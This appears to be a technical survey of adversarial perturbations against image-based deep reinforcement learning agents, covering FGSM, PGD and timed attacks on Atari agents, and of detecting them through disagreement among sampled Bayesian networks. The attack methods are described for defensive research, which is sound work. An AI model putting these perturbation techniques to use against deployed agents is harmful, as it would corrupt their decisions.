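# Detecting adversarial observations in deep reinforcement learning with Bayesian convolutional networks

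## How attacks on an agent's observations work

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose actions by trial and error, and many of the resulting agents act on images, such as a video game screen or a camera view. Small, deliberate changes to those images can make an agent choose badly, even when a person would not notice them. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) gives an early example from the Atari game Pong. On the original image, the trained agent picks the right action, which a caption in *Adversarial attack and defense in reinforcement learning* identifies as "down". On the altered image, it picks "noop" (no action), misses the ball and loses the point.

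One proposed safeguard converts the agent's network into a Bayesian convolutional network, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The system samples versions of this network and measures how much their outputs differ for each frame. It raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold.

### The agent and what it sees

At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, which in Pong includes the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles. The agent receives an observation $x$ of that state, takes an action $a$, and gets a reward $r$, a number such as +1 for winning a point. The environment then moves to a new state. Papers on Atari games often call the agent's input a "state" too, but the distinction matters here because the attacks described below change the observation without changing the state.

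A policy $\pi(a|x)$ is the agent's rule for acting: it assigns a probability to each action, given the observation. The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The Q-value of an action is the return to expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

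A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates the Q-value of every available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. The agents that Huang and colleagues attacked read the last four screen images, because a single image would not show which way a ball is moving. The software first converts each image to greyscale, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and rescales its brightness to run from 0 to 1. The four images together form one observation, or frame, which contains 28,224 numbers.

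Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second type of agent, whose network outputs the action probabilities directly. It keeps each updated policy close to the previous one, which makes training more stable. It also trains a critic, a network that estimates the value $V(s)$, the expected return from the current state $s$.

### Computing a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an observation, computed to make the agent choose a different action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalises such attacks as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. The attacker may replace the agent's observation with anything from an allowed set, usually a neighbourhood of the true observation. The agent acts on the replacement, but the environment transitions from its true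 state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses the same framework and defines the optimal adversary as the one that minimises a given policy's expected return.

The most common allowed set limits the change to any single pixel:

$$x' = x+\delta,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon .$$

With brightness between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon=0.01$ lets the attacker change each pixel by at most one hundredth of the range from black to white. Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the total change across all pixels (the $\ell_1$ norm), which allows large changes in a few places. In their second Pong example, the best perturbation of this type was a fake ball drawn lower than the real one.

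Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that such small changes matter because neural networks behave largely linearly. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$. If the attacker shifts every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even when the limit on each change stays fixed. For a unit connected to all 28,224 inputs of an Atari observation, $\varepsilon=0.001$ shifts the sum by about $28m$, as much as switching 28 pixels with average-sized weights from black to white.

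The same reasoning gives a fast attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, treats the network as if it were linear around the current input and takes one step:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ represents the network's weights, $y$ is the correct answer, and $J$ is the loss, which measures how far the output is from $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows which way to change each pixel to raise the loss.

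Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size $\alpha$ and, after each one, brings the result back inside the allowed set:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x_k,y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ is the projection onto the nearest allowed point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, but PGD has become a standard strong attack on agents too. The attack by Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also designed for classifiers,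 searches for the smallest change that still produces the wrong output.

### The first attacks on trained agents

Huang and colleagues tested FGSM on four Atari games, using agents trained with DQN and with two methods that learn action probabilities, TRPO and A3C. In many cases $\varepsilon=0.001$ cut the agent's score by half or more. The scores of DQN agents tended to fall most. A change of 0.001 is smaller than one brightness step in an 8-bit image, which has 256 levels, so the perturbation disappears if the image is stored in that format again. An attacker therefore could not deliver it by tampering with the screen or the saved image, and would have to change the numbers on their way into the network, which is a strong assumption. A perturbation of 0.01 covers about two and a half brightness levels, so it would survive being stored as an 8-bit image.

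In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) independently attacked an A3C agent that played Pong from smaller images (42 by 42 pixels). They also compared FGSM with random noise. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the agent, and only noise of about 0.05 did serious damage, whereas FGSM succeeded at far lower levels. The direction of the change therefore matters much more than its size.

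Attacks on observations can also work outside games. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, applied FGSM to a DQN agent in a highway-driving simulator. Its mean reward fell from 30.63 to 5.87 and its collision rate rose from 0.03 to 0.50. The agent reads 25 numbers describing the traffic, so the result tells us little about attacks on images, but it shows that an attack can succeed without tens of thousands of inputs.

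### What the attacker knows and can reach

A claim about a defence is hard to assess without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker can do. Most published attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, but may train a separate agent on the same task, compute perturbations for that agent and use them on the target. Huang and colleagues found that these perturbations did less harm the less the attacker knew, but still lowered the score significantly in most games, so keeping the weights secret gives only partial protection.

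Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the agent's input. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, assumed an attacker who can read the agent's memory but cannot write to it or rewind the game. This restriction is a problem for ordinary FGSM when the input is a stack of four images, because FGSM computes a change for all four at once, and the attacker can no longer alter the three already in memory. Tekgul and Marchal point out that an attacker who could rewrite the memory would not need subtle perturbations.

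The attack ratio is the share of frames in an episode that the attacker alters. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) notes that most earlier studies perturbed every pixel of every frame with white-box access, and it examines more restricted attackers. Kos and Song had already found that attackers can alter fewer frames if they time the attack well. Perturbing every tenth frame of Pong, about 125 frames per episode, had little effect. Perturbing about 120 frames per episode was very effective when they chose frames in which the critic's value estimate was high, which is when the agent is close to scoring. Computing a perturbation on every tenth frame and reusing it on the next nine also worked as well as computing a new one each time. Sparse attacks are difficult for a detector because the few altered frames, which matter most, are mixed in with many clean ones.

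A static attacker is unaware of the detector. An adaptive attacker knows about it and tries to evade it, for instance by searching for a perturbation that changes the agent's action without triggering the alarm. Detection rates against static attackers are easier to obtain, but they are little help in predicting what an adaptive attacker could do.

### How an agent differs from a classifier

Many of these attack methods come from image classification, where the attacker tries to make a model mislabel a single image. They also apply to agents, with some changes.

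The FGSM formula uses a correct label $y$, which comes with a classifier's test image but not with a frame of Pong. Huang and colleagues used the agent's preferred action instead, assuming that a trained agent usually chooses well. The loss is then low when the network puts nearly all its probability on that action, and the attack pushes probability away from it. A DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so its choice stays constant under almost any tiny change to the image and the gradient is zero. The attacker therefore converts the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax function to calculate the gradient, while the agent continues to choose actions as before.

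The harm also differs from that of an attack on a classifier. A wrong label is a failure in itself, but a wrong move while the ball is at the far end of the court may not affect the score. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can lose nearly all the information in its observation in open ground and still recover, while the same loss on a narrow bridge makes crossing virtually impossible. Errors also build up, since each wrong action leads to a new state from which the agent must act, possibly one it rarely met in training.

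Zhang and colleagues put a bound on this accumulation. Let $D$ be the largest difference that any allowed perturbation can make to the agent's action probabilities, measured as total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. Let $R_{\max}$ be the largest reward in absolute size, and $\tilde V$ the value under the optimal adversary. Then

$$\max_{s}\big(V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big)\;\le\;2\Big(1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)R_{\max}\,D .$$

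For $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, the factor in front of $D$ is about 19,800. Returns in that setting lie between −100 and 100, so the bound is informative only when $D$ is below roughly 0.01. The bound gives a reason to train policies whose action probabilities barely change under perturbation, but it is a poor estimate of how much an actual attack will reduce returns.

Agents have one advantage over classifiers, because an attacker must keep up with a running game. Atari games run at 60 images per second, and after subtracting the agent's own response time, Tekgul and Marchal estimated that an attacker in Pong has about 16 milliseconds per frame. On their hardware FGSM took 1.3 milliseconds. An attack that first averages gradients over many frames took 5.3 seconds, far too long unless the attacker can freeze the game. If each PGD step takes about as long as FGSM, a dozen steps would just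 fit. Carlini-Wagner searches are slower still, and Kos and Song considered optimisation-based attacks often impractical against agents for that reason. But faster hardware loosens the time limit, and attackers can avoid it almost entirely with universal perturbations, which they compute beforehand and add to any frame.

### Detecting an attack and withstanding one

A defender can try to make the agent act well on perturbed frames or try to detect the perturbations. Researchers have worked more on the first approach. Kos and Song reported in preliminary tests that retraining a Pong agent on perturbed frames helped it resist FGSM, but Zhang and colleagues found that in most environments this method, taken from classifiers, either made training unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks. Their method adds a penalty during training whenever an allowed perturbation would change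 the agent's action probabilities, and it made agents trained with DQN, PPO and DDPG more robust.

Training of this sort protects against perturbations up to a certain size, but an attacker can use larger ones. Tekgul and Marchal downloaded DQN agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' method and attacked them in five ways. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the agent kept a perfect 21 at $\varepsilon=0.01$ against all five attacks. At $\varepsilon=0.02$ its average score fell to between −14.6 and −21, hardly better than that of an undefended agent. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the decline was more gradual. The robust agent still scored about 30 at $\varepsilon=0.02$ and dropped to about 21 at $\varepsilon=0.05$. Robust training also lowered the Freeway score without any attack, from the ordinary agent's 34 to 30.

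A detector is useful even for an agent with robust training. When an attack goes beyond what the training covered, the agent keeps playing and cannot signal that its choices have become worthless. An alarm at least gives an operator or a fallback controller the chance to step in. Huang and colleagues had already named test-time detection as a direction for future defences.

Attackers can target more than an agent's observations. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work since 2021, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by whether they target the agent's state information, its actions, its rewards or the model itself. They list detection as one of five families of defence, along with adversarial training, competitive training against a learning opponent, robust learning and defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of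 a first. They find no universal solution and warn that detectors may miss highly stealthy attacks. A detector that examines only frames would also miss an attack that corrupted the rewards during training and left the images unchanged.

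## Turning a convolutional policy into a Bayesian one

A detector based on disagreement needs many versions of the agent's network that give similar outputs on familiar frames but can differ on unfamiliar ones. Bayesian methods produce these versions by treating the weights as unknown and using the training data to infer which values are plausible.

### The posterior over weights

The calculation starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights that the designer chooses before seeing any data. The likelihood $p(\mathcal D|w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the training data $\mathcal D$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

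$$p(w|\mathcal D)=\frac{p(\mathcal D|w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal D)},\qquad p(\mathcal D)=\int p(\mathcal D|w)\,p(w)\,dw .$$

To predict an output $y$ for a new frame $x$, such as an action or a return, a Bayesian network averages over the posterior. In practice it draws $T$ sets of weights and averages their predictions:

$$p(y|x,\mathcal D)=\mathbb E_{w}\big[p(y|x,w)\big]\;\approx\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p(y|x,w_t),$$

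where $w$ and each $w_t$ follow the posterior.

If different weights fit the training data equally well, the sampled networks may give different outputs for a frame that the data barely cover. This disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty. The detector keeps the $T$ outputs separate and reduces their spread to one score.

Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a network of useful size. The usual Atari network has three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 64 filters, a layer of 512 units, and one output per action. With six actions it has about 1.7 million weights, and the integral for $p(\mathcal D)$ runs over all of them. Practical methods therefore replace the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w)$ that a computer can sample from. But even for networks with one hidden layer, there are simple cases in which neither of the two most popular choices of $q$, described next,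 can match the exact posterior's uncertainty, however well the training goes.

### MC dropout

Dropout sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero on each training pass, which reduces overfitting. Engineers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. They described each weight matrix as

$$W=M\,\mathrm{diag}(z),\qquad z_j=0 \text{ with probability } p,\ \text{otherwise } 1,$$

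where $M$ holds the learned weights, $p$ is the dropout rate, and $z_j=0$ removes unit $j$. They showed that ordinary training with dropout and weight decay approximately minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between this $q$ and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, which is a probability model over functions. A network that somebody has already trained with dropout therefore needs no retraining.

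Each forward pass draws a random mask for each dropout layer, and so samples one network. If a single dropout layer acts on the 512-unit layer at a rate of 0.5, each pass keeps about 256 units, and there are $2^{512}$ possible networks, all built from the same $M$. For each frame, the system runs $T$ passes with fresh masks and records the outputs. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots, but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate of the mean and spread.

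Their derivation assumes dropout before every weight layer, but convolutional networks usually apply it only near the end. They did the same in a test on LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits, placing one dropout layer before the last fully connected layer. They rotated an image of the digit 1 to produce 12 images and ran 100 passes on each. The predicted label changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7 as the digit rotated. For the images in the middle, the sampled probabilities of the winning label could range from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so a single pass might have predicted 5 with very high confidence.

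The same paper describes an agent controlled by a dropout Q-network in a simple two-dimensional world. The agent had nine "eyes" that each sensed three colour intensities, and the network applied dropout at a rate of 0.1 before every weight layer. For each decision, the agent ran one pass with dropout on and took the action with the highest estimated value, a way of exploring known as Thompson sampling. Its average reward passed 1 within 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for an agent that explored by occasionally acting at random. It stopped improving after about 1,000 batches because it was still sampling its moves. A detector can avoid this problem by using the ordinary network to choose actions and the random passes only to compute the score.

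### Bayes by Backprop

Dropout has one rate for a whole layer. Bayes by Backprop, which Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, gives every weight its own normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. Training adjusts all of these parameters, written together as $\theta$, to minimise

$$\mathcal F(\mathcal D,\theta)=\mathrm{KL}\big[q(w|\theta)\,\|\,p(w)\big]-\mathbb E_{q(w|\theta)}\big[\log p(\mathcal D|w)\big].$$

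The first term, the complexity cost, penalises $q$ for moving away from the prior, and the second penalises a poor fit to the data. Their sum differs from the KL divergence between $q$ and the true posterior only by $\log p(\mathcal D)$, which does not depend on $\theta$, so minimising the sum also minimises the divergence.

Each training step draws a standard normal number $\epsilon_i$ for every weight and sets

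$$w_i=\mu_i+\sigma_i\epsilon_i,\qquad \sigma_i=\log(1+e^{\rho_i}),$$

where the second formula keeps $\sigma_i$ positive. The program then computes the usual backpropagation gradient for $w$ and, after some scaling and shifting, uses it to update $\mu_i$ and $\rho_i$. If noise in a weight would spoil the fit, training makes its $\sigma_i$ small. If the data hardly constrain a weight, its distribution stays near the prior.

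The method doubles the number of parameters, to about 3.4 million for the Atari network, and treats the weights as independent. It also needs a prior. Blundell and colleagues used a mixture of two normal distributions centred on zero, one wide and one narrow, and got worse results when they let training adjust the prior too. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, gives default standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.5 for the two distributions.

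Training in small batches also requires choosing how to divide the complexity term among them. If the data make $M$ batches, the simplest rule adds $1/M of the term to each batch's loss. Too large a share keeps the weights near the prior and inflates the spread, while too small a share makes the network overconfident. The rule is clear only for a fixed data set, which a reinforcement learning agent does not have.

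*A Comprehensive guide to Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Variational Inference* (2019) extended the method to convolutional networks and described this as a first. *BBQ-Networks* (2017) had already used the method in a Q-network, but for a dialogue system, which does not take images as input.

### A Bayesian last layer

A cheaper design leaves the convolutional layers as they are. In the Bayesian deep Q-network (BDQN), which Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar (2018) proposed in *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks*, an ordinary network turns the frame into 512 features $\phi(x)$, and only the final layer, $Q(x,a)=\phi(x)^\top w_a$, is Bayesian. Once the features are fixed this is linear regression, and its posterior has an exact formula:

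$$C_a=\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma_\epsilon^2}\Phi_a\Phi_a^\top+\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}I\Big)^{-1},\qquad \bar w_a=\tfrac{1}{\sigma_\epsilon^2}C_a\Phi_a y_a,\qquad w_a\sim\mathcal N(\bar w_a,C_a).$$

The columns of $\Phi_a$ are the features of past frames on which the agent took action $a$, and $y_a$ holds the corresponding target values. The designer sets the noise variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ and the prior variance $\sigma^2$. For a new frame, the variance of the Q-value is $\phi(x)^\top C_a\,\phi(x)$, which the system can compute without sampling. Refitting the layer means inverting a 512 by 512 matrix, which takes less than a second. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar refitted it periodically with 100,000 experiences from the agent's memory.

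The variance is high when the features point in a direction that past frames rarely covered. If an altered frame produces features similar to those of past frames, its variance will be low, however much the pixels have changed. $C_a$ does not depend on the targets $y_a$, so contradictory targets do not raise the variance. The variance also scales with the square of the feature vector's length, so doubling every feature quadruples the variance.

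BDQN was built for exploration, and it does not seem to make the agent play worse. In the median game of the 15 Atari games tested, it scored about three times as much as double DQN, the ordinary agent it extends.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and ensembles

Given enough time, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from the posterior itself. It treats the current weights as the position of a ball on a surface whose height is $-\log p(w|\mathcal D)$. It gives the ball a random push, uses the gradient to simulate its path in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation.

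Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is hard to use here because every step needs the gradient over all the data. A typical Atari agent trains for 50 million steps and updates its network on 32 experiences every four steps, for a total of 12.5 million updates. Its memory holds a million experiences, so one exact gradient takes as much computation as 31,250 updates. At 100 steps per path, four proposed samples would take as much computation as the agent's whole training. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is therefore mainly useful as a standard for checking faster methods on small networks and fixed data.

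The usual non-Bayesian alternative is an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. In a bootstrapped ensemble, each member also trains on its own random resample of the data. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) reduced the computation this requires by sharing the convolutional layers and splitting the network after them into 10 "heads", each with its own 512-unit layer and outputs. This network ran about 20% slower than DQN on the same machine. It has about 16 million parameters, nearly five times as many as the Bayes by Backprop version.

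On Atari they gave every head all the data, because resampling made little difference to the scores. They acknowledge that this is no longer a true bootstrap. The heads still differed, and they attribute this to the random starting weights and each head's separate training targets. Sharing the convolutional layers makes the heads less varied, and ten heads give only ten samples, whereas dropout can supply as many as the defender has time to compute.

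### What reinforcement learning changes

A classifier's training set is fixed and comes with correct labels. A DQN makes its own labels. For an experience in which action $a$ on frame $x$ gave reward $r$ and led to frame $x'$, the target is

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(x',a';\theta^-),$$

where $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the network's weights. Part of the "data" in $p(w|\mathcal D)$ is therefore the network's own earlier opinion.

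Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show how uncertainty can get lost in this process. Suppose state $s_1$ always leads to $s_2$ without reward, and the agent's belief about the value of $s_2$ is $Y\sim\mathcal N(\mu_Y,\sigma_Y^2)$. Ignoring the discount, the agent should be equally uncertain about $s_1$. If it fits a belief $X\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2)$ for $s_1$ by squared error and treats $X$ and $Y$ as independent, it minimises

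$$\mathbb E[(X-Y)^2]=(\mu-\mu_Y)^2+\sigma^2+\sigma_Y^2 ,$$

and the best choice is $\sigma=0$. The agent ends up certain about $s_1$ although it is unsure what comes next. Bootstrapped DQN avoids this because each head learns from its own targets, so a head that overrates $s_2$ will also overrate $s_1$.

This matters a great deal for exploration, where the agent should seek out uncertain futures. It probably matters less for a detector, which must detect whether the current frame is strange. A score that included uncertainty about the distant future might cause false alarms on clean frames.

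The data also shift as the agent improves, because a better policy reaches different states. Replay, the memory from which a DQN draws its training examples, typically keeps only the last million experiences, so after 50 million steps the agent has discarded 98% of what it saw. It is unclear whether to condition the posterior on the million or the 50 million, because the old experiences shaped the current weights, but through targets that came from worse networks. In linear regression, the posterior's standard deviation shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so the two choices would give standard deviations that differ by a factor of about seven.

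In the bachelor's thesis *Uncertainty Based Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Schwartz (2025) tested how retaining old data affects BDQN. At each refit, BDQN's code multiplies the accumulated statistics by $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a forgetting factor, and adds the new batch. The total settles at the equivalent of $1/\alpha$ batches, or 100 for $\alpha=0.01$ and about one for $\alpha=0.9$. Of the six settings Schwartz varied, $\alpha$ had the most influence. In a task that rewarded the agent for naming handwritten digits, uncertainty clearly fell during training only at $\alpha=0.01$. At 0.5 and 0.9, sampling made the agent choose an action other than its preferred one on about half of all steps. The network was small and had no convolutional layers, but the formula is the same as on Atari. The agent's apparent uncertainty therefore depends partly on the engineer's choice of $\alpha$.

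Someone who wants only a detector can avoid much of this trouble by training the agent, freezing it, recording a large set of frames under the final policy, and fitting the posterior to those frames. This is especially easy with a Bayesian last layer, which needs only one matrix inversion per action. The posterior is then based on a fixed data set, though the targets are still the network's own estimates.

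### Value networks and policy networks

Most of this work concerns networks that estimate values. Disagreement between sampled Q-networks is measured in units of the game's score and may not affect which action is chosen. Two samples could differ by five points on every action and still rank the actions identically, or differ by a tenth of a point and swap the top two.

The sampled versions of a Bayesian policy network output action probabilities, so their disagreement is about which action to take. A well-trained policy can still spread its probability among several actions if they are equally good, as they may be when the ball in Pong is far away. The score has to separate this aleatoric uncertainty from epistemic uncertainty, which reflects a lack of knowledge.

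Training is also harder to describe in Bayesian terms. PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers that of actions that turned out worse. Its objective is not the log-probability of any data, so it doesn't provide a likelihood for Bayes' rule without further assumptions. PPO also discards its data after each round of updates, which makes it even harder to say what the posterior is conditioned on. Dropout will still run in such a network, but it is unclear what it approximates. It also disturbs training, because PPO limits how far each action's probability may move from its old value, and new dropout masks change that probability even when the weights stay the same.

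One way around this is to make only the critic Bayesian and measure disagreement about the value $V(s)$. Another is to record the frozen agent's actions on many frames and train a Bayesian classifier to predict them, which restores fixed data and a proper likelihood. But the uncertainty is then about what the agent would do, not what it should do, and an attack on the agent may affect the classifier differently because it is a separate network.

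### The objection to dropout

In 2016 Ian Osband objected that dropout approximates a posterior poorly, because the spread it produces need not shrink as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer later gave a short proof. Dropout training minimises an average loss over the data at a fixed dropout rate. Copying every example a thousand times leaves that average unchanged, so the trained network and its spread stay the same, whereas an exact posterior would become much narrower.

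The problem is easy to see with a single weight, using formulas from *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis. Suppose $n$ noisy measurements of a quantity average 1, and the noise and the prior both have variance 1. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, which falls from 0.71 after one measurement to 0.10 after 99. With dropout at a rate of 0.5, the sampled weight is either 0 or $m$, and the best $m$ is $n/(n+1)$. Its standard deviation is $m/2$, which rises from 0.25 after one measurement to almost 0.50 after 99 and approaches half the measured average as $n$ grows.

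There are three main replies:

- **Tune the rate.** *Deep Insights* shows that in linear regression the best dropout rate falls to zero as the data grow without limit, so the spread does vanish if somebody optimises the rate. Results in deep networks were mixed. With some noise settings the Bayesian objective was a good guide to the rate that predicted best on test data. With another it favoured a rate of 0.5 over no dropout, although 0.5 predicted worse.
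- **Learn the rate during training.** A variant called concrete dropout does this. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers it especially suitable for agents, since their changing data make tuning by hand harder. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer accept that it improves the approximation but point out that it comes with no guarantee on the error, and it does nothing about the uncertainty lost through the targets.
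- **Use an ensemble with randomised priors.** This replaces dropout altogether. Each member $k$ outputs $f_{\theta_k}(x)+p_k(x)$, where $p_k$ is a random network that never trains. Training makes the sums agree on the data, but away from the data the different $p_k$ can keep them apart. With linear models and normal noise, the method gives exact posterior samples.

The objection is less serious for a detector. If the spread is too wide by the same factor on every frame, setting the alarm threshold on clean frames would correct for it. Osband's proof also compares whole data sets, so the spread could still be wider on rare frames than on common ones within the same set. The one-weight example is more worrying, because its spread grows with the size of the output. If a deep Q-network behaves similarly, clean frames with high Q-values will get high scores. Kos and Song's well-timed attacks hit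 frames with high value estimates, so false alarms would be most common on the frames where a real attack does the most harm.

Osband, Blundell and colleagues raised a different worry, that if a large network is trained for long enough, all its dropout samples may fit every data point and so agree with one another. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar tested double DQN with a dropout rate of 0.5 on four Atari games. It did worse than the agent without dropout on all four and sometimes worse than random play, and its average score in Pong never rose above −17 in 50 million steps. They blame poor uncertainty estimates, but dropping half the units on every pass could also have stopped the network from learning the game, and they did not separate the two explanations. Dropout has also done poorly at recognising unfamiliar states.

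### Which layers to make random, and the cost

BDQN, bootstrapped DQN and the LeNet test all put the randomness after the convolutional layers, which is a weakness for detecting attacks. A perturbation passes through the convolutional layers first, and if those have fixed weights, every sampled network computes the same distorted features and can differ only in how its later layers process them.

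Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) compared the two designs on image classifiers in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*. They trained three types of network on German traffic signs and on satellite images that may contain aircraft: an ordinary network, one with random final layers, and one with randomness in every layer. The table gives their percentage accuracy on attacked images when $\varepsilon=0.10$ and the random layers are trained with Bayes by Backprop. Square is a black-box attack that uses random search.

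| Images and attack | Ordinary network | Random final layers | All layers random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, PGD | 2.4 | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| Traffic signs, FGSM | 28.8 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| Traffic signs, Square | 15.3 | 71.7 | 80.2 |
| Satellite images, PGD | 1.8 | 22.6 | 28.4 |
| Satellite images, FGSM | 45.4 | 59.7 | 58.5 |

Random final layers give most of the benefit and took less time to train. But Pang and colleagues computed every attack against the ordinary network and then showed the same images to the Bayesian ones, so some of the gain may have come from perturbations that did not transfer well between networks. Pang and colleagues also measured accuracy, and a network can classify attacked images correctly without showing more disagreement on them. The comparison gives some support for random final layers, but it doesn't establish whether they are the better choice for a detector.

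Saving computation is a stronger reason to keep the convolutional layers deterministic. In the Atari network, these layers have only about 5% of the weights but do about 83% of the arithmetic, because each filter slides over the whole image. If they are random, 10 samples take 10 times as much computation as one ordinary pass. If only the later layers are random, the system can compute the convolutional features once and reuse them, so 10 samples take about 2.5 times as much. If only the last layer is random, 100 samples add about 3% to the computation of one pass.

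The number of random draws also depends on the sampling method. Bayes by Backprop needs one for every random weight, about 1.6 million per sample even when the convolutional layers are fixed, whereas dropout on the 512-unit layer needs 512. Gal and Ghahramani note that the passes can run in parallel, so on suitable hardware the score need not take longer to compute. This is realistic for a network as small as the Atari one, but there would be more reason to keep the randomness in the last layers on a robot with a large vision network and limited power.

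## Computing an uncertainty score for each frame

Several formulas can reduce the $T$ sampled outputs for a frame to a single uncertainty score, and they may rank the same frames differently. Some measure only how much the samples disagree, while others also include uncertainty that all the samples share.

### Scores from action probabilities

Suppose sampled network $t$ gives action $a$ the probability $p_t(a)$, and let $\bar p(a)$ be the average of these probabilities over the $T$ samples. The entropy of a distribution measures how evenly it spreads its probability:

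$$H(p)=-\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a).$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely, at 0.693 nats for two actions and 1.79 for six.

Predictive entropy, $H(\bar p)$, is the entropy of the averaged distribution. It measures total uncertainty and so mixes the epistemic and aleatoric parts. It is high if every sampled network is undecided, but also if each is confident and they contradict one another. Expected entropy is the average of the separate entropies $H(p_t)$. It measures the indecision within each network, which is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting it from predictive entropy leaves the mutual information between the output and the weights:

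$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big[p_t\,\|\,\bar p\big].$$

The second form shows that mutual information is the average divergence of the samples from their mean, so it is zero only when all the samples agree. It is the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) describes it as the information about the weights gained by learning the right answer for this input. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) applied the split to reinforcement learning, where it separates the risk from a wrong model from the risk due to noise.

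The variation ratio is a cruder score, $1-f/T$, where $f$ is the number of sampled networks that give the most common top-ranked action. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) used it alongside predictive entropy and mutual information on attacked images of digits in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*. It measures disagreement between networks, so it is mainly epistemic, but it ignores how close the other actions were to each network's top choice. If the software instead samples each network's action from $p_t$, the variation ratio also reflects aleatoric uncertainty.

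Some detectors use the variance of the sampled probabilities, averaged over the possible outputs, as the uncertainty score. Smith and Gal showed that this average is, up to a constant factor, the first term in a series expansion of mutual information, which may explain why the ad hoc score works reasonably well.

### An example with four networks

The table shows these measures for an agent with two actions and four sampled networks. Entropies and mutual information are in nats. The software breaks ties in favour of the first action.

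| Probabilities from the four networks | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Variation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9), (0.8, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8) | 0.693 | 0.413 | 0.280 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.4) twice, (0.4, 0.6) twice | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 | 0.5 |
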